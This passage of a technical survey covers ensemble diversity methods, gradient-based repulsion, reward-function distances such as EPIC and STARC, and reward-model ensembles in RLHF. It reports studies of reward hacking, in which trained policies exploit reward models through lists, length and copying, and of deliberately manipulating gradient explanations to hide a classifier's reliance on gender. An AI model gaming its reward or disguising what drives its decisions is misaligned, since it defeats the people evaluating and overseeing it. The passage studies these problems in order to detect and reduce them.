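3. For every image, it computes a squared distance between each two members' unit vectors, d² = (s − s′)ᵀ C (s − s′), where C is the covariance matrix of the training images. This gives more weight to directions in which the images vary more.
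4. It turns the distances into similarities with the usual kernel, using the median rule separately for each image, and averages the similarities over the batch.

Using only the true label saves time, because computing a gradient for every class would take one backward pass per class. Dividing the gradient by its length is necessary because the length depends mainly on confidence. If the logistic function converts a linear rule's output into a probability, the gradient at a red circle is (1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the true label. This gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, whichever rule the member follows. After normalisation, the colour and shape rules again have gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart if all directions have equal weight.

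Normalising the gradients also removes some redundant diversity. The member (3, −2) makes the same decisions as the colour rule, although its weights are far from the colour rule's. Its unit gradient is only 0.58 from the colour rule's, compared with 1.41 for the shape rule's.

Pushing input gradients apart conflicts less with fitting the labels than pushing outputs apart, because two ensemble members can make the same confident, correct prediction on a training photo and still have different input gradients there.

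The main drawback is slower training. With ten ResNet-18 members on CIFAR-100, an epoch of FoRDE took about 101 seconds, compared with 31 for a plain ensemble. FoRDE needs an extra forward and backward pass to compute the input gradients and another backward pass to find how they depend on the weights. Local independence training, which also requires second derivatives, took about 1.5 times as long as plain training on Ross and colleagues' much smaller networks.

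### Ten members in each space

Trinh and colleagues compared repulsion in all four spaces using the same network, a ResNet-18, with ten members per population and five random seeds. The corrupted test sets include 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Population | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
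|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 81.8 | 54.3 | 96.3 | 78.1 |
| Weight repulsion | 81.7 | 54.2 | 96.2 | 78.0 |
| Output repulsion | 80.1 | 51.9 | 95.8 | 77.1 |
| Feature repulsion | 82.1 | 54.8 | 96.4 | 78.1 |
| Local independence training | 81.9 | 54.4 | 96.4 | 78.2 |
| FoRDE, all directions equal | 82.1 | 54.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| FoRDE, weighted by variance | 81.4 | 56.1 | 96.1 | 80.5 |
| FoRDE, tuned mixture of the two | 82.1 | 55.3 | 96.4 | 79.1 |

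Repelling outputs again lowered accuracy, and repelling weights again changed almost nothing. FoRDE with equal weights avoided the underfitting but was no more robust to corruption than the plain ensemble. Only the versions that used the variance of the images to set the weights improved clearly on corrupted photos. The robustness therefore came from the weighting rather than from comparing gradients. On TinyImageNet, the weighted version raised accuracy on corrupted photos only from 31.8% to 32.2%.

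Trinh and colleagues attribute the robustness as much to each member's sensitivity as to the differences between members. If a unit vector's component in one direction grows, its components in other directions must shrink. Strong repulsion along high-variance directions therefore makes every member depend more on those directions and less on low-variance ones. They cite earlier evidence that relying on low-variance features is harmful when images are corrupted.

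They also gave the other ensembles a prior on the first layer's weights that contained the same information about variance. This raised the plain ensemble's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photos from 78.1% to 78.7%, compared with 80.5% for FoRDE. The information evidently helps more when it is used in the repulsion. It's unclear how much of FoRDE's remaining advantage comes from greater diversity, since the kernel may just reduce each member's sensitivity to low-variance directions more strongly than the prior does.

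Adding members to a plain ensemble can provide some of the same robustness. Using a wide residual network, Trinh and colleagues found that ten FoRDE members did at least as well on corrupted images as thirty plain ones. The two ensembles take about the same time to train, because each FoRDE member takes about three times as long as a plain one, but the ten FoRDE networks need a third of the memory and make predictions faster. On clean images, FoRDE's log loss was slightly worse than that of a plain ensemble of the same size.

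The best evidence that gradient repulsion changed behaviour is a measurement of disagreement on CIFAR-100. FoRDE's members had more varied gradients than a plain ensemble's, and the part of their uncertainty that comes from disagreement was also higher at every level of corruption. Trinh and colleagues conclude that "there could be a connection" between the two kinds of diversity. They didn't plant rival rules in the photos, so the extra disagreement may not come from members following different rules.

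*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews the use of gradient diversity against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Many attacks alter the input along the loss gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. If the members' gradients point in different directions, an alteration that fools one member is less likely to fool the rest. Klein also lists input gradients among the possible places to apply repulsion, although the last-layer method in his thesis compares outputs.

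### Different gradients, same predictions

Trinh and colleagues say their approach guarantees that members are different functions, because a function's input gradients determine it up to a constant. If two members' gradients differ at some input, their outputs must differ at inputs close to it. But those inputs may never occur, or the difference may be too small to matter.

Nor do equal gradients in training imply equal functions. Gradients determine a function only if we know them at every input, and FoRDE computes them only at training inputs. Consider the rule

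f = x₁ − 2 · relu(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

On red circles and blue squares, x₁ − x₂ is zero, so the relu term is inactive and the rule has the same output and gradient as the colour rule. On a red square, the term is active and the output is −1. The rule therefore gives a positive label only to objects that are both red and circular. Gradient repulsion exerts no force between this rule and the colour rule, so the method could miss this alternative.

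The opposite problem, in which gradients differ but decisions don't, is easy to create. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any single function of the input to every logit of a network leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. This extends the constant logit shift described earlier. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an image classifier. After the alteration, heat maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of a picture instead of the football, while maps based on probabilities stayed the same.

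FoRDE avoids this problem if it uses log-probabilities, because the shift cancels. Trinh and colleagues define the network's output as a logit but later treat it as a log-probability. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the log-probability.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that even with log-probabilities, a function's gradient can change a lot while its output barely changes. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000(x₂ − 1)) to the colour rule changes its output by at most 0.001 on any input, but changes its gradient at a red circle from (1, 0) to (1, 1). They also warn that when a network classifies an example with high confidence, the gradient of the loss is so close to zero that noise can easily dominate it. FoRDE scales every gradient to length 1, so on such examples it may be pushing apart gradients that are mostly noise.

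Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a more general result. They assume that real data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, where d is much smaller than D. Photos, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. For almost any choice of gradients, there is a second classifier that agrees with the original on the whole surface but has nearly the chosen gradients. After rescaling, the mean squared error between its gradients and the target is at most d/D, because the classifier's values on the surface determine the slope only along the surface and leave the other D − d components free.

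In their loan example, a classifier gives a weight of 0.9 to an applicant's gender and 0.1 to income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. It can then add 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because this term is zero for every real applicant. The weights are now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes the classifier appear to depend almost entirely on finances. The cosine between the old and new gradients is only 0.04, so local independence training would treat the two classifiers as almost perfectly diverse, even though both discriminate against the same women.

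Anders and colleagues produced the same effect in networks that classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photos. They trained copies that kept the original outputs but had gradients in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

These researchers manipulated the gradients deliberately. Ordinary training puts little pressure on gradients to change this way, but repulsion does, because it rewards members for having different gradients and the free components are the easiest to change. In 2018, Ross and colleagues applied their penalty to networks that classify handwritten digits, and the networks developed very large gradients for pixels that never change, such as those in the corners. They also warn that members can divide the pixels between them. If two members judge colour from different pixels of the same red circle, their gradients are at right angles even though both follow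 the colour rule.

### Which directions should count

FoRDE's variance weighting is an imperfect remedy because it discards differences in all directions where the training data never vary, including the one that separates the colour rule from the shape rule.

The squared distance (s − s′)ᵀ C (s − s′) equals the variance of (s − s′) · x over the training inputs. For linear rules with gradients of length 1, (s − s′) · x is the difference between the two rules' outputs, apart from a constant. The weighting therefore turns gradient distance back into a kind of output distance on the training inputs, where colour and shape coincide.

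We can compare this with the problem of unused pixels by adding a third input x₃ to the example, a corner pixel that is always 0. The table gives the distance between some pairs of members, with weights in the order colour, shape and pixel. The variance in the last column is computed over equal numbers of red circles, blue squares, red squares and blue circles.

| Pair | Decisions | Equal weights | Weighted by training variance | Weighted by variance with mixed inputs |
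|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | Different | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 0) | Same | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) | Same | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the rival rules are as far apart as two copies of the colour rule that differ only in how they treat the unused pixel. Weighting by the training variance makes both distances zero. The version of FoRDE that did best on corrupted photos would exert no force between the colour and shape rules, though it would push (3, −2) away from the colour rule. In real photos, colour and shape rarely coincide perfectly, so the force between such rules would be weak but not zero.

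Labelled data alone can't solve this problem, because if colour and shape always match in training, the difference between them is as constant as a corner pixel that is always black. The last column is correct for all three pairs because colour and shape vary separately in the unlabelled inputs, while the pixel stays constant. Gradient repulsion therefore still needs unlabelled inputs, or someone who knows how the data can vary, unless one accepts that members may differ only in irrelevant directions.

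Ross and colleagues' 2018 experiment with computer-drawn shapes fits this account. They labelled only pictures in which the shape's size, horizontal position and vertical position were all above or all below their medians. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a short list of numbers, on the full dataset, which included pictures with some of these values above their medians and others below. When they applied the penalty to gradients with respect to the autoencoder's numbers, one member learned the horizontal rule and another the vertical rule almost perfectly. The member that learned the size rule was less accurate because the autoencoder had mixed size with position.

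*Predicting is not Understanding* likewise uses OOD data to estimate the surface on which realistic inputs lie, then requires members to be independent of each other and aligned with that surface. Without this restriction, it argues, virtually every model would count as severely underspecified. The surface's estimated number of dimensions also limits how many members can be mutually independent. In practice, fewer members than this fit the data, and the training loss of the rest stays high. The number that fit is therefore a rough measure of how many rules are compatible with the data.

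The order of the steps also matters. FoRDE normalises gradients before weighting them, so a large component in an irrelevant direction can shrink the relevant part. Suppose gender and income are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The weighted distance between the two loan classifiers is then 1.0, although they make identical decisions. The distance from the original to a different classifier, with a weight of 0.1 on gender and 0.9 on income, is only slightly larger, at 1.25. In an appendix to the 2019 study, Ross and colleagues propose projecting the gradients onto the directions in which the data vary before taking the cosine. For the two loan classifiers, this gives a cosine of exactly 1, as it should.

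Projection is difficult when the surface is curved, because the relevant directions change from one image to the next. Anders and colleagues estimated these directions from neighbouring training images for the digits and clothing. The CIFAR-10 photos were too sparse for that, so they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. After projection, the gradients of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar. The projected gradients were also harder to manipulate when Anders and colleagues trained networks specifically to manipulate them.

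### Text

A word can't change by a tiny amount, so a network's output has no derivative with respect to a word. Language models first convert each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and researchers take gradients with respect to these numbers. But only a finite set of embeddings correspond to tokens, and a small step away from one of them gives numbers that don't correspond to any token. So members could easily have different gradients and still agree on every possible text.

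*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that the gradients of language models are easy to change. The researchers merged a trained model with a second network that dominated the trained model's gradients without affecting its predictions. The combined gradients could, for example, make it seem that the model relied only on very common words such as "the". The method worked for classifying text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions.

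It would make more sense to compare gradients only along steps that lead to real tokens. Replacing token a with token b changes a member's output by approximately

(e_b − e_a) · ∇f

where e_a and e_b are the tokens' embeddings. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every position in a sentence, from which one can estimate the effect of every possible replacement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, running the model on each edited sentence would take 50,000 forward passes per position. If the training sentences mention only red circles and blue squares, the estimates for replacing "circle" with "square" in a sentence about a red circle might separate a colour rule from a shape rule.

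The difference between two embeddings isn't small, so these estimates could be badly wrong. They may work better for picking replacements on which members seem most likely to disagree. One could then run every member on the edited sentences and use them as unlabelled inputs for output repulsion, although some would make no sense.

Researchers could also avoid tokens by taking gradients with respect to the features of a frozen language model. Trinh and colleagues did the equivalent for images, training ensembles of ten small networks on the last-layer features of a pretrained vision transformer. FoRDE outperformed the other ensembles on both ordinary and corrupted CIFAR photos, and its members disagreed more on photos from other collections. For both text and images, the members' gradients could still differ in directions along which the features of real inputs never vary.

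## Distance between reward functions

Comparing classifiers by their outputs avoids counting two networks as different when symmetries in their weights make them compute the same function. A classifier's output is also close to its decision. A reward function outputs a score, and an agent must then look for the actions that earn the highest total score. Since many different reward functions lead to the same actions, a population of learned reward functions can be diverse in its outputs but redundant in the behavior it produces, even if we compare the outputs on every possible input.

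### Scores that lead to the same choices

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the straight-line distance between two rewards can therefore be very large when they rank all policies identically, as R and 1000R do, and very small when they rank them in opposite orders, as 0.001R and −0.001R do.

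*Potential shaping* is a less obvious symmetry. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). One picks a number Φ(s) for every state s, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount, so a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Over an episode of T steps, nearly all the added terms cancel:

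Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term on the right goes to zero as the episode gets longer, and Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping gives no policy an advantage. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a converse from the same 1999 paper, that any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward and some environment.

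Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons, and these leave another symmetry. A person reads two responses to a prompt x and picks the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response y₂ beats y₁ is

σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. Adding any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference. A model that scores two responses 1 and 0, and another that scores them 101 and 100, both give the better response a 73% chance of winning. This is potential shaping for an episode with a single step, in which the prompt has potential −C(x).

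### Far apart but equivalent, close together but opposed

Suppose an agent starts at s₀, moves to A or B, and then moves to the end. The discount is 0.9. The reward R₁ is 1.0 on leaving A and 0.9 on leaving B. R₂ is R₁ shaped with potentials of 10 at A, −10 at B and zero elsewhere. R₃ is R₁ with the reward on leaving B changed to 1.1.

| | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to A | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| s₀ to B | 0 | −9 | 0 |
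| A to end | 1.0 | −9 | 1.0 |
| B to end | 0.9 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Discounted total through A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discounted total through B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

R₁ and R₂ are 19.03 apart over the four transitions, yet both make A the better choice by the same margin. R₁ and R₃ are only 0.2 apart, but R₃ makes B the better choice.

With the usual kernel and a width of h = 4, the similarity is 0.99 between R₁ and R₃ and almost zero between R₁ and R₂. Repulsion on raw outputs would therefore favour a population of R₁ and R₂, which agree, over one of R₁ and R₃, which don't.

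The four rewards can change in four independent directions. Three of these are shaping, by the potentials of s₀, A and B, and only one changes the gap between the two choices. In larger environments, an even smaller share of directions matters. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 32 · 4 · 32 = 4,096 entries. Skalse and colleagues count only 32 · 3 = 96 directions that affect how it orders policies once the environment's transitions are known. A random push would lie almost entirely in the other 4,000.

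### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) to ignore scaling and shaping. It starts by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn from distributions that the user chooses. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′. Raising the potential Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average for leaving s by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Changes to Φ(s′) also cancel, so all shaped copies of a reward have the same standard version.

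EPIC then draws transitions from a *coverage distribution*, computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards on them, and returns

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This correlation-based distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Scaling a reward by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged, but negating the reward flips its sign. A reward for collecting red objects is at distance 1 from a reward for avoiding them, while the squared cosine and CKA treat the two as identical.

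Suppose in the example that each reward depends only on the state the agent leaves, and that EPIC's averages weight all four states equally. EPIC then gives R₁ and R₂ the correct distance of 0. On the four transitions the agent can make, R₁ and R₃ have a correlation of 0.99 and a distance of 0.07. Moving to A or B is worth much more than moving to the end under both rewards, and this similarity outweighs the difference in how they rank A and B. If the coverage distribution contains only the two moves from s₀, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

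A small distance does carry a guarantee. If an agent follows the best policy for R_B when R_A is the true reward, its loss, called *regret*, is at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often some transition occurs under the two optimal policies than under the coverage distribution. The bound holds in any environment with the same states and actions, provided K covers the transitions the policies make there. But it is loose, since with a discount of 0.9 the factor in front of K‖R_A‖D is 160.

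Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the returns of trained agents in a maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Two reward functions, one learned from reward labels and one from comparisons, were 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Agents trained on them got returns of −5.47 and −5.57, against −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward. Two reward functions learned from demonstrations were 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward, and agents trained on them got returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

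They also built a reward called Mirage to defeat the method. It matches the true reward almost everywhere but pays more at one remote spot than at the goal. An agent trained on it scored −30.4. The EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward depended on whose movements supplied the transitions:

| Source of the transitions | Distance from Mirage to the true reward |
|---|---|
| An agent moving at random | 0.017 |
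| An expert heading for the goal | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Mirage poses the same problem as the missing red squares. If the data contains only red circles and blue squares, a reward for redness and a reward for roundness correlate perfectly, so their distance is 0. If it contains equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71.

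When the coverage is broad enough, comparing reward functions can reveal differences that don't show in the behaviour of trained agents. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that also ranks A first but puts C ahead of B. Agents trained on either reward go to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's least favourite. If both rewards assign 1, 0.5 and 0 to their first, second and third-ranked outcomes, their correlation is 0.5 and so is their EPIC distance.

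### STARC

Because EPIC is independent of the environment, its averages include transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from the end back to A. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may be inaccurate on such transitions because they never appear in its training data. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that uses the environment's dynamics, but Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still influence it.

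Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, *STARC*, for a given environment. It has three steps:

1. Standardise each reward to remove shaping. This step also removes differences in how a reward splits the same expected payment between an action's possible outcomes. An action with two equally likely outcomes is worth the same whether they pay 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.
2. Divide the result by its size, which removes positive scaling.
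3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to carry out the first step uses the value V(s), the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

The expectation is over the states S′ that action a can lead to. In the example, with a random choice at s₀, R₁ and R₂ both become 0.045 for moving to A, −0.045 for moving to B, and 0 for the two later moves. R₃ has the same values with opposite signs. After each is divided by its size, the distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0, and the distance between R₁ and R₃ is 2, the largest possible.

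EPIC puts R₁ and R₃ close together because it measures loss on a different scale. An agent that chooses B when R₁ is the true reward loses 0.09 out of 0.9, which is small compared with the rewards. But no available choice loses more than 0.09, so the agent has lost as much as it could. Skalse and colleagues argue that loss should be measured against the gap between the best and worst policies. By this standard, a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss.

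STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. Suppose policy π₂ scores at least as highly as π₁ under R₂. Switching from π₁ to π₂ then loses at most a constant times the STARC distance times the difference in R₁ return between the best and worst policies. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards give the same ordering of policies. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no reward distance can have such a lower bound in every environment, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well and choosing the wrong one loses nothing. STARC avoids this problem by defining the distance for a fixed environment.

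Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Using a different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

Larger environments require estimating the distance from samples, which makes the estimates noisy. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, though the true distance is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for an unrelated random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but an optimiser that increases the estimated distance could exploit the noise. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards with only a few transitions.

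### Could these distances drive repulsion?

No published work seems to use EPIC or STARC to push the members of a population apart. The closest is *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), which claims to be the first work to put EPIC into an optimisation objective. It matches the reward behind a pretrained skill to the reward for a new task, so it brings rewards together instead of separating them.

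STARC's normalisation would cause trouble in the small example, because every reward that favours A has the same normalised form, however strong the preference. The distance between two such rewards is exactly 0 and small changes don't alter it, so it provides no gradient to push them apart. Once one member's preference flips, the distance jumps to 2. Environments with more choices don't have this problem, because normalised rewards can move smoothly from one set of preferences to another.

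Leaving out the normalisation would restore a force here. The standardised versions of R₁ and R₃ are 0.13 apart, and those of R₁ and R₂ coincide. Increasing the distance requires changing the gap between A and B. Members could then also move apart by changing scale, so something else has to fix their scale. Comparisons partly do this, because doubling all the scores changes the predicted probabilities.

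If all the trajectories that people compare share a start state and an end state, shaping changes every total reward by the same amount, so the labels can't be used to tell a shaped reward from the original. Repulsion on raw rewards could then keep pushing members apart through shaping forever without any loss of fit. With a standardised distance, shaping would no longer increase the distance between members.

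### Reward models that differ by seed

Developers use learned rewards at scale in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. A penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model keeps the responses from changing too much. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods search for high scores, so they also find bad responses that the reward model overrates, a problem called *reward hacking* or overoptimisation.

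An ensemble could catch such responses if its members disagreed about them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with plain ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. They formed ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

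If each member adds its own prompt-only constant C(x), the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore began by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂) for each training pair, which pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. The scores 101 and 100 from the earlier example move towards 0.5 and −0.5.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The table shows the results of using the models to choose among many sampled responses. The win rate is the share of prompts for which a larger reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the starting model. Each ensemble used the average of its members' scores.

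| | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Two models choose the same response, shared pretraining | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| Two models choose the same response, different pretraining | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Win rate, one reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Win rate, five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Win rate, five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Changing the pretraining seed produced much more variety among reward models than changing the fine-tuning seed, and led to better choices of response. However, two models can give their top scores to different responses out of 64 and still both score the same bad responses highly. On the Reddit task, a random summary scored 0.67 on average, and a model's top-rated summary scored 2.88 under that model. That summary scored 2.63 under models with the same pretraining and 2.35 under models with different pretraining,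 which is 89% and 76% of the apparent gain over a random summary. Some of that gain is real improvement, but much of it could be error that the models share.

In RLHF on the Reddit task, the reward models agreed less on average about how to rank the policy's responses as training went on, especially with a weak penalty and between models with different pretraining. This added disagreement wasn't enough to protect the smallest models. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the larger evaluator scored the policies at about −0.4 whether they were trained with one reward model or an ensemble. Reducing λ to 0.01 lowered the score to −1.78 with one reward model, −1.31 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and −0.82 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds.

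Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits. When they trained assistants for helpfulness, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The same patterns appeared in policies trained on single members and on ensembles whose members had different pretraining. The researchers conclude that the members all rated these responses highly.

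In the human data, about 8% of the preferred replies and about 8% of the rejected ones were lists, so a reward model that was indifferent to lists should have fitted nearly as well as one that rewarded them. Yet policies trained on three of the five members wrote lists about half the time, and so did the policy trained on the average of all five. The other two members apparently rewarded lists less, but not by enough to offset the other three in the average.

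Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles can be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad responses but too confident far from the training data, where all members extrapolate the same way. Their larger evaluator may have shared the problem, since it was trained on the same preference data. A separate language model, prompted to judge the responses, detected more reward hacking in RLHF than that evaluator did.

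### Adapters with different weights

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to make reward models disagree by separating their weights. The ensemble's five members share a language model and differ only in their low-rank adapters, each the product of two matrices, B and A. Training stacks the A matrices of all five members and favors a high ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall size. The ratio is largest when all the rows have equal length and are at right angles to one another.

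This is a form of repulsion in weight space, so a member can partly satisfy it by changing A and cancelling the change in B. Random high-dimensional rows are also almost perpendicular before training starts. Forty random rows of 4,096 numbers already reach about 99.9% of the maximum ratio, so the term can do little except stop training from aligning them.

The loss fits only the average of the members' scores to the human choices. One member can score the rejected response 1 point higher if another scores the chosen one 3 points higher. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from members that don't fit the data, and these are not rival hypotheses in the sense used here.

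On conversations with an assistant, the average score of the diverse adapters matched people's choices 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. On Reddit summaries, both kinds of adapter reached 69.7%.

Zhai and colleagues also measured disagreement on the most important responses, those from overoptimised policies. They trained one policy against each kind of ensemble and tracked the standard deviation of the members' scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly at first, so good responses became hard to tell from overoptimised ones. With diverse adapters, it kept rising gradually. This is the best evidence that separating the members' weights helped them disagree about exploits, though the two ensembles scored responses from different policies. The standard deviation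 also includes any constant that a member adds to its scores for every response to a prompt. If one member scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10, the standard deviation is 5 on each response, even though both members agree on which is better.

Policies trained to maximise the diverse ensemble's average score still overoptimised badly, but subtracting the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores from the reward removed the problem on the summaries, as judged by a larger reward model that stood in for human preferences. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can discourage good responses merely because they are unusual.

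### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several reward heads on one Gemma language model with the same data. The heads disagreed about responses in a standard benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, which the paper interprets as meaningful variation in what they had learned. But nobody had optimised those responses to score highly with the heads, so the result doesn't show whether the heads would disagree about responses that exploit them.

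*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) introduces Adv-RM, which uses an ensemble of reward models to search for poor responses that score highly, then adds them to the training data. This made RLHF more stable but took about three times the usual compute. Because the search relies on disagreement between ensemble members, it may miss poor responses that all of them rate highly, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

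Using models from different companies is a more drastic way to get variety than changing a seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on school maths problems, using Qwen itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families to judge whether its solutions were correct. The reward was the average log-probability that the four evaluators gave to the answer "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. Using models of different origins was therefore not enough to stop the average from rewarding wrong solutions, though the result doesn't show that all four evaluators approved of them, because an average can rise even if one evaluator's score is low.

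Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why adding members helps so little. Suppose J evaluators have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, and any prompt-only constants are the same for all of them. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ² [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five evaluators reduces the variance of the error to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505σ², about the same as averaging two independent evaluators. If the errors are identical, disagreement is zero and averaging doesn't help.

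Searching harder makes the remaining error matter more. For errors whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, Afrin and Shihab prove that choosing the highest-scoring of K responses loses at most

2 √(2v log K)

in expected quality, relative to the best of the K. Here v bounds the spread of the average score's error, and for bell-shaped errors it is simply the variance. With ρ = 0.5, going from five evaluators to a hundred lowers this limit by about 8%. Sampling 140 responses instead of 64 raises it back to where it was. Prompt-only constants don't affect this limit.

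Afrin and Shihab also prove that the evaluators' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all of them overrate lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Detecting the error requires additional assumptions or outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks answers.

Pushing members apart could still produce one that doesn't share the error. RLHF continually produces unlabelled responses of the kind on which members need to differ, but neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues used them for this purpose. One could take pairs of responses to the same prompt and apply the D-BAT or ACE loss to each member's predicted probability that one response beats the other, since the prompt-only constant cancels out of this probability. If a list and a plain reply were equally good, the loss would push one member towards preferring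 the plain reply, and the human data would do little to prevent this. A few human labels on such pairs could then show which member to trust.

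## Distance between policies by what they do

A reward function only scores behaviour, so researchers have to train an agent on it to find out what the agent will do. They can run two policies directly and compare what happens, although some of the earlier methods compare the policies' weights or single actions instead.

### Weights, actions and visited states

*Stein Variational Policy Gradient* applies Liu and Wang's update to the parameters θ of each policy. The population aims at the distribution

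p(θ) ∝ q₀(θ) · exp(J(θ)/α)

where J(θ) is the policy's *return*, the total reward it earns on average, and q₀ is a prior. A larger α weakens the pull of the reward relative to the repulsion. The usual motive is exploration. *Application of variational policy gradient to atomic-scale materials synthesis* (2020) used the method because each episode took 10 to 40 seconds, so it helped to have several agents gathering experience in parallel. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) still relies on repulsion between parameters to keep its policies from collapsing into one. Since the kernel compares weights, all the symmetries described earlier apply.

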